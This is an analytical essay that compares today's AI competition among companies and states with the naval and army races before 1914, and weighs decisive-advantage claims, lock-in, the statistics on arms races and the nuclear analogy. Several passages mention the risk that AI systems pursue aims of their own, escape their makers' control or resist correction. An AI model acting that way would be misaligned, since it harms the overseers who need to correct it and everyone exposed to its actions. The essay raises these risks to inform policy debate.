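Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a more detailed version of Donald Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins. Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq. If progress were fast enough, he argues, a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

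He thinks this advantage would work even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a treaty is unlikely to hold, because any party could break it and race to a decisive lead. A large lead would at least let the United States slow down for safety, perhaps by six months at the critical point.

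Joffre's argument about miles and Aschenbrenner's argument about months both reason that a small head start leads to total victory. Generals in 1914 could have checked that reasoning against recent wars. Nobody has fought a war with superintelligence, so there is much less evidence for or against Aschenbrenner's version.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the claim about nuclear weapons in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that even a country with AGI could not count on destroying a well-prepared rival's arsenal in a first strike. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or deliver bombs in some other way. Even a country with a far stronger economy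 and army would not dare to invade such a rival. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

A simple calculation supports Fearon. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. But the attempts may not be independent. An attack on the command system that all the launchers share could disable them together, so it matters whether the defender has disconnected that system. Rendall and colleagues also object that Fearon discounts superintelligence partly because nobody can yet conceive of it, although a threat that is hard to conceive of can still be likely. Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea that a few months'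 lead would be enough, since a nuclear power has had decades to hide and protect its weapons.

AI could also matter enormously without giving anyone a decisive advantage. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) say that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations, a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's. Rendall and colleagues add that, besides a lead, his strategy would require China to refrain from attacking while it fell behind and the American government to use its advantage to improve safety. The winning government could also use the technology to establish a dictatorship at home.

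Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, right or wrong. A government that expected its rival to gain a disarming weapon next year might attack this year, even if the weapon would never have worked. Germany similarly feared the larger army Russia would have by 1917, and the war came before anyone could learn what Russia would have done with it. Mueller suggests making AI facilities hard to destroy, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance such as shared technology. Threats would work poorly against cyberattacks and sabotage, because the victim might not know whom to punish.

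In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which governments can only guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. The years before 1914 offer some support for Kreps, since a slow and visible shift in the balance of power gave German generals time to argue for war before the change was complete. But a sudden shift would leave governments no time to correct a false alarm, and competitors have strong reasons not to be transparent.

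So far, the belief in a decisive advantage has not led to the preventive war that Mueller worries about. Rendall and colleagues suggest that this is partly because policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres would also be extremely risky. Policymakers' view may change if AI systems visibly begin to improve themselves rapidly. Taiwan would be an obvious place for a crisis because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

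### The belief that someone else will build it anyway

Officers before 1914 treated war as something that was coming, and thought they could decide only who would be ready. People in AI companies often treat superintelligence the same way. They have better grounds for this than the officers had, because several companies in two countries can build powerful models and nobody can recall the models already released for download.

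The claim that somebody will eventually build advanced AI is much easier to defend than the claim that they will build it just as soon if one company stops. If one leading company stopped and its rivals reached the same point a year later, researchers would have gained a year to study alignment. The belief that others will build it anyway also confirms itself, because each company can point to the others as proof. To test it, an executive would have to find out what rivals would do if they could see everyone slowing down, and watching them race won't reveal that.

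### Money, data centres and technological lock-in

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Companies that build on this scale sign long contracts for chips and electricity and often borrow to pay for them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and says that only financial and physical constraints limit them. But the need for money slows a company only until it has raised the funds, and after that it needs new products to repay its lenders and justify its share price.

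Suppose a company owns $10 billion worth of chips that will be obsolete in five years. The chips lose about $5.5 million in value every day, so leaving them idle for 60 days would cost about $330 million. The company would lose much less if it stopped only the training of new models and used the chips to serve customers. In this respect a data centre is more flexible than a mobilisation plan, which could not be paused or used for anything else. But if lenders and shareholders have paid for models that do not yet exist, a promise to delay those models indefinitely would disappoint them.

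Competition for customers adds to the pressure. *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026) reports a warning from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, that companies are so desperate to win customers that they release products before understanding their flaws. Wooldridge fears an accident that would shatter confidence in AI, just as the burning of the *Hindenburg* in 1937 shattered confidence in airships.

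In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall examines a longer-lasting kind of lock-in, asking why countries adopted nuclear weapons and then could not give them up. One cause is the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to control before people understand its dangers and hardest to control afterwards. In 1945 many scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb.

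The other cause is that nuclear weapons seem to prevent ordinary wars but carry a small yearly risk of a catastrophic one. If that risk were 1% a year, a president would face about a 4% chance of nuclear war in a four-year term, but the chance over a century would be 63%. Those in office can reasonably hope that the disaster will happen under a different government. Rendall applies this to AI in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of his argument, using an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which competing companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung earns them five times as much as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

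Rendall recognises that the comparison is imperfect. Many researchers think humanity has to get through the danger of superintelligence only once, after which a well-aligned system would keep people safe. If so, the risk would not accumulate for centuries as it does with nuclear weapons. Rendall replies that alignment may be a long and messy process and that a solution might not last. In either case, the ladder fits the present stage well, since companies earn money from each new model and cannot tell which model will be too dangerous.

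Florian Rabitz, a political scientist, argues that governments find it hardest to cooperate on a new technology at the start, when they are uncertain about it and their capacities differ most. Cooperation becomes easier later, but by then people have built their industries and habits around the technology. A shock can sometimes make cooperation possible sooner. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the arrival of the atomic bomb briefly led people to consider proposals that would have seemed absurd before, including an international body that would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The American version of this proposal failed, and the review concludes from this that rivals will not accept a plan that preserves one country's lead.

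### What could loosen these beliefs

Each of the beliefs before 1914 had a possible remedy that was practical at the time, and the AI counterparts have similar ones.

| Belief or commitment | What might have loosened it before 1914 | What might loosen it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small lead brings total victory | War games that took the trenches of 1904–05 seriously | Exercises that test whether better models can defeat a prepared nuclear power |
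| It will happen anyway | Treating each peaceful settlement as evidence that war was avoidable | A slowdown by several companies that evaluators confirm |
| Waiting makes us weaker | A joint limit on German troops and Russian railways | Limits that leave both the leader and the follower secure |
| The plan has no alternative | An eastern deployment plan that the staff kept up to date | Written and rehearsed procedures for slowing down, and loans that do not depend on the next model |

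Evidence alone may not change minds, since officers interpreted the Russo-Japanese War to suit what they already believed. It helps if the people testing an established belief do not depend on it for their careers. A government could ask its submarine commanders, who know how their boats hide, to judge Aschenbrenner's claims about finding submarines, and let AI researchers try to prove the commanders wrong.

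The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 suggest that at least one belief has already weakened. In January Amodei still considered slowing down impossible, but by the autumn he was proposing a way to do it, with the public support of his main American rivals. The closest equivalent before 1914 was Churchill's proposed naval holiday, but Tirpitz never proposed that both sides build more slowly. AI researchers can also dissent far more openly than German staff officers could. Moltke's doubts about a quick victory stayed within a small circle, and the army went on preparing the same attack.

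The belief in a decisive advantage has changed much less. Amodei still wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's insistence that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Executives have become less sure that the race is unstoppable, but they are still sure that losing it would be a disaster. Because of that fear, they can come to see the race as unstoppable again as soon as a rival appears to be catching up.

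Leaders who change their minds also need a plan that people can carry out. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser wanted a different war from the one his army had prepared, and Moltke could tell him that nobody had worked out how to fight it. The employees' letter of July 2026 asked the American government to build the tools for a slowdown before anyone needed them. Until it does, a president who decides in a crisis that AI development must slow down may, like the Kaiser, find that nobody has worked out how to do it.

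## How well the comparison holds

Anyone who uses Europe before 1914 as a warning about AI has to defend two independent claims: that the arms race helped cause the war, and that competition in AI resembles that race in the ways that contributed to war.

### Edward Grey's verdict

Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, was sure of the first claim. He wrote in his memoirs that the growth of armaments in Europe and the fear it caused "made war inevitable". He thought each country armed to feel secure, but mainly became more aware of its neighbours' strength and more afraid of them.

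Grey had a personal interest in this conclusion, because if the war was inevitable, he could not have prevented it. He admitted that he used to lie awake at about four in the morning wondering whether he could have. He dwelt most on the idea of going to Berlin after the ambassadors' conference of 1912 and 1913 to propose that the powers hold a similar conference in every new crisis, but he never convinced himself that the Germans would have used it fairly. Richard Haldane, who had negotiated in Berlin in 1912, thought that few wars in history had been inevitable and saw no good reason to believe that this one was. He expected that if the powers had gone on keeping the peace, the cost of armaments would eventually have become intolerable.

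The naval race does little to support Grey's view. Britain had in effect won it by 1912, relations with Germany then improved, and the war began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia in which battleships hardly mattered. Bönker still sees an indirect link. Losing the race made German elites panic about their country's place as a world power, and Bönker thinks Germany would not have taken the risks it did in July 1914 without that panic. This claim is hard to test because the same people were also panicking about the Russian army.

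Grey blamed armaments in general, and his case is stronger for armies than for fleets. German generals argued for an early war largely because they expected Russia to be too strong by 1917. Russia's military expansion gave them their best argument, so the army race plausibly contributed to the war, although historians still dispute what Germany's leaders intended in July 1914. Grey's claim that armaments made war "inevitable" is too strong, since heavily armed powers had settled every crisis between 1905 and 1913 without fighting each other.

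An arms race can turn a quarrel into a war even if it didn't cause the quarrel. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that the most destructive great-power wars of the twentieth century followed or became entangled with smaller conflicts that drew in major powers. They divide the risk into stages: a small conflict breaks out, great powers join opposite sides, the conflict escalates, and attempts to calm it fail. The assassination in Sarajevo belongs to the first stage, while armaments and war plans matter mostly in the last two.

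Suppose the powers face five serious crises in ten years, each with a 5% chance of ending in a general war. The chance of at least one war is about 23%. If heavier armaments raise the risk in each crisis to 15%, that chance rises to about 56%. The arms race would then be a major cause of any war that followed, even though it had started none of the crises.

### Statistics on arms races and war

Political scientists have tried to test the connection between arms races and war by counting disputes. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each, he estimated how fast the two countries' military spending had been growing and multiplied the rates, intending the result to be high only if both were arming quickly. By this measure, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

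Critics found faults in both Wallace's measure and his sample. The product of the two growth rates can be high when one country arms very fast and the other hardly at all, since growth of 27% and 3% gives the same result as growth of 9% and 9%. Wallace also split the world wars into many separate wars between pairs of countries, so several of his 23 cases were parts of the same war. Some of his evidence that arms races lead to war therefore comes from the First World War, so using it to explain 1914 is partly circular.

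In a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) recoded both the disputes and the arms races from 1816 to 1970. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no such build-up before them. Diehl found no reliable relationship between build-ups and war, but the sample included only about a dozen arms races, so he could easily have missed a moderate one.

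In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample compared several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation whichever measure and list she used, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table shows Wallace's result beside one test from each later study.

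| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Susan Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

All three studies have a selection effect, because they start from disputes that had already broken out. If an arms race frightens two countries into avoiding a dispute, that case never enters the data. For example, if 100 pairs of rivals without an arms race had 50 disputes and 10% of those became wars, there would be five wars. If 100 pairs with an arms race had only the 15 most bitter disputes and 20% of those became wars, there would be three. Someone who looked only at disputes would conclude that arms races double the risk of a dispute becoming a war, although in this example they prevented two wars.

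*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence against the idea that arming deters conflict. In more recent data on 2,324 confrontations between rivals, 21% of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 8% of the others. These rates are close to Susan Sample's, but the measure of build-ups behind them is provisional.

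The remaining difficulty is that something else may cause both the arming and the fighting. Two countries that claim the same province will probably arm, and may fight over it whether or not they do. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) therefore asked researchers to find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and his co-authors used a statistical model to try to account for hostility between the two countries and still found the link, but no dataset contains a direct measure of how much two governments feared each other.

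We can learn only a little about 1914 from these studies. Susan Sample found that 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race led to war. At the rate she found for disputes without an arms race, about four would have. If arms races caused the whole difference, they caused about ten of the 14 wars, but nobody can tell from the totals whether a particular war was one of the ten. Nearly three-quarters of the 53 disputes ended without war, so anyone who had predicted war from the arms race alone would usually have been wrong.

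### Differences in how the competition works

The statistical studies concern states and their armed forces. Whether their lessons, or those of 1914, apply to AI depends on how similar the competitions are. Some differences make the AI race look safer than the naval race, and others make it look more dangerous.

Unlike a dreadnought, which had one purpose, AI is a general-purpose technology. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile. He applies Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which military spending grows by more than 10% a year, compared with a usual 4% or 5%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre puts the share at roughly 1%. AI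 companies invest far more, but mostly to sell products.

This is a good reason not to call the whole competition an arms race, but the competition can still be intense. Scharre notes that Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. A government that knows this history has more reason to compete over a technology like AI than over any single weapon. It also has more to lose from limits on AI, which would hold back its economy as well as its army. But rival countries can both gain from the same medical discovery, whereas Britain gained nothing from a new German battleship.

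The main competitors in AI are companies, which governments can regulate. Scharre gives the example of financial markets, where computers that trade in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. A single trader who slowed down would only have lost money. The US government could impose a similar rule on American AI companies, but no authority in 1909 could have imposed one on Britain and Germany. The comparison with 1914 therefore understates what is possible within one country, but it is about right for the United States and China, since nobody can regulate both.

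The think tank CEPA adds that the leading AI companies seek profits and do not build weapons. That is less reassuring now that OpenAI has a deal with the Pentagon. A company can also neglect safety to pursue profit as easily as a navy can neglect it to pursue security.

Progress in AI is also much harder to measure than the number of warships, and the Admiralty badly misjudged even German shipbuilding in 1909. CEPA complains that statistics on the AI competition are so numerous and inconsistent that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. In this respect, the comparison with 1914 understates both the danger of miscalculation and the difficulty of verifying limits on AI.

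Knowledge about AI spreads faster than knowledge about battleships did. Germany completed its first battleship of the *Dreadnought* type almost three years after HMS *Dreadnought* entered service. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that OpenAI showed in September 2024 that models could benefit from reasoning step by step before answering, and that DeepSeek released a model that did this only four months later. Competitors also train their models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

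If leads are this short, taking large risks to gain one makes less sense. A leader that slows down also slows the followers who copy it, so it would lose less by holding back than the Royal Navy would have. But fast copying also keeps competitors close together, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are most dangerous when everyone can see how close they are. Some leads do last, such as those in the most advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft, which Arbel and Tokson note depend on factories and experience that can't be downloaded. They doubt that self-improving AI systems would create a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed casts some doubt on that assumption.

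### The three risks of an AI race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Europe before 1914 is a different kind of guide to each.

American leaders talk about losing the lead in AI the way Churchill talked about losing naval supremacy, as something their country could not survive. They are right if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. But if rivals can catch up within months, the United States is in a position closer to that of Germany, which fell behind at sea and remained a great power.

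Nuclear weapons are the largest difference when it comes to war between the great powers. A minister in 1914 could believe that his country would win a general war and be better off afterwards, but an American or Chinese leader can hardly believe this about a nuclear war. This is the best reason to expect a different outcome. Rendall and colleagues warn that deterrence might still fail. An AI race could tempt governments, especially those of weaker states that are losing ground, to hand nuclear decisions to AI. The Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a precedent. Leaders might also risk a nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

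Scharre worries that each side may automate more of its forces to keep up with the other, until fighting moves too fast for political leaders to limit or stop it. The mobilisation timetables created similar pressure, but over days rather than seconds. Deterrence makes a great war less likely than it was in 1914, though such a war would be far more destructive. The July crisis is therefore a better guide to how a great war could start than to how likely one is.

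The naval race had no counterpart to the risk of losing control of AI. A dreadnought could sink or blow up, but it could not pursue aims of its own, and building the most dreadnoughts made a navy safer from its rivals. The First World War ruined some of its victors, but the damage came from the fighting rather than from their own ships. In an AI race, the winner may be the first to be harmed by the system it built.

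This difference gives AI rivals a stronger reason to cooperate than Britain and Germany had. Rendall and colleagues note that no state benefits if another loses control of superintelligence, so each has an incentive to give its safety methods away. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

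A shared danger restrains people only if they believe in it and fear it more than defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some Americans once said "Better dead than Red". They also describe the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will go ahead. The naval race before 1914 differed in this respect, because a careless shipyard endangered mainly its own crews.

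### Whether "race" is the right word

In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the word "race" suggests a finish line and a winner who gains a decisive edge. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who thinks Chinese companies are behind American ones "but not by years" and would probably reach superintelligence soon after them. Wang would rather talk about winning "the AI future", which includes building power stations and getting businesses to use the technology. Roggeveen thinks the importance of being first depends on the situation. Being first to the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but being second, third or fourth may have mattered much less in the Cold War.

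The naval race before 1914 had no finish line, since Tirpitz and Fisher could always order another ship. The lack of one in AI development is therefore a weak objection to the comparison. Arbel and Tokson use the point more effectively against politicians who promise to win. They argue that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation, and that anyone who wants this should say so openly.

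Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, raises the more important objection that going fast may not benefit even the fastest. In her Time essay *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she compares AI developers to people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks somebody else may run, and tells himself, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". AI companies often justify themselves in much the same way. One side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but Grace warns that the AI may be the winner of this one.

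Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that the companies are going fast and say they are racing, but disputes whether speed will win them the prize. "Race" is therefore a reasonably good description of how the competitors behave, but a poor guide to what they should do. The word can also encourage haste, as Scharre warned in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) and Arbel and Tokson warn again.

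Dropping the term "arms race" would not remove the pressure to hurry. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. An AI company with loans to repay would also face deadlines, even if American officials never mentioned China.

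### The nuclear analogy

Most writers who look for a precedent for AI choose nuclear weapons rather than battleships. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that use the nuclear comparison. The table compares both precedents with AI.

| | Europe before 1914 | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main competitors | Governments, with private shipyards and arms firms | Governments | Companies, with governments behind them |
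| What inspectors can count | Ships, and less usefully soldiers | Uranium, plutonium and missiles | Chips, but not what a model can do |
| Civilian use | Almost none for a warship | Power stations and medicine | Most of the economy |
| Danger to the owner | Cost, and the fear it causes abroad | Accidents and unauthorised use | Systems that nobody can correct |
| Outcome | World war | No war between the superpowers so far | Unknown |

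Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI than the pre-1914 arms race in the scale of the danger and in the practical means of control. Scientists foresaw a catastrophe before the technology existed, and governments with good reason to hate each other still found it in their interest to avoid one. Limits on advanced chips also work somewhat like limits on uranium and plutonium. The American plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed. According to one study in the review, the later treaty against their spread succeeded because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from others.

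Some nuclear lessons concern safety work directly. Soviet spies learned the secrets of the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work the review covers, concludes that a company should not leave safety research until just before it builds powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind, leaving it little time. Another study in the review finds that countries share complicated safety technology only when they trust each other a lot, since explaining how it works can reveal secrets. A method for aligning a model that only its developer fully understands is therefore harder to share than a simple lock.

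The years before 1914 are more useful than the development of the atomic bomb for understanding competition in public. Armies and government laboratories built the bomb in secret and had no customers, whereas before 1914 shipbuilders needed orders, newspapers ran campaigns, and ministers had to win votes in parliament. Bönker describes fleet reviews and ship launches as performances of national power that kept adding to hostility after Britain had won the naval race. Announcements of new AI models, with their rankings and talk of American leadership, play a similar role. The earlier period also offers more cases of organised opponents who ended up supporting the effort. Neither precedent involved a profitable consumer product that might escape its makers' control.

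According to the review, an analogy can be valuable even when the two technologies differ greatly, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. This is also a fair defence of comparing AI with the battleship race. But people who use history this way can only draw questions from it, which they then have to answer with evidence about AI.

### Reasoning from a single case

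Europe before 1914 is enough to refute the claim that sincere promises of restraint always slow an arms race, because one counterexample disproves a general rule. But this one case cannot show how often such promises fail or what would have happened without them.

The choice of case matters as well. People remember the Anglo-German rivalry because a world war followed, and several other rivalries ended differently.

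| Rivals | What they built | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, 1840s to 1860s | Steam-powered and then armoured warships | No war between them |
| Argentina and Chile, 1890s to 1902 | Battleships and armoured cruisers | Arbitration and an arms limit |
| Britain and Germany, 1898 to 1914 | Battleships | War |
| United States, Britain and Japan, 1916 to 1922 | Battleships | A treaty, but war with Japan in 1941 |
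| United States and Soviet Union, 1949 to 1991 | Nuclear weapons | No direct war |

Five hand-picked rivalries cannot establish how often arms races end in war any more than one can, but they show how much the conclusion depends on which rivalry is chosen. Suppose a reader is unsure whether half of all arms races end in war or only a tenth. If she picked one at random and it had ended in war, that would favour the higher figure by five to one. If she picked it because it ended in war, she would learn nothing about the rate, since she would have found a war in either case. Most people who cite 1914 are in the second position.

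Choosing the Cold War as the analogy because it ended peacefully would be the same mistake as choosing the pre-1914 arms race because it ended in war. If the Cold War had ended in nuclear war, few people might be left to draw lessons from it. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of a superpower war to crisis management that succeeded, sometimes only barely, and do not take it as evidence that the risk was low.

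People have also drawn very different lessons from the naval race. Bönker notes that some have used it to illustrate the folly of militarism everywhere, and others to contrast a diseased Germany with a sensible Britain. During the Cold War it became a lesson about deterrence. Because the race has been used to support so many conclusions, it is weak evidence for any of them until someone specifies which part of the history supports that conclusion.

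A better method is to take one mechanism at a time and look for cases where it was present but the outcome was different. Americans and Soviets, for example, feared each other at least as much as Germans and Russians did in 1914 but did not go to war, so mutual fear alone is not enough to cause one. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the difference partly to direct communication between the superpowers, a shared understanding of what would lead to nuclear war, and the hours leaders had to decide. The new hotline between Washington and Beijing would help with communication, but it would not give leaders more time if automated forces were already fighting.
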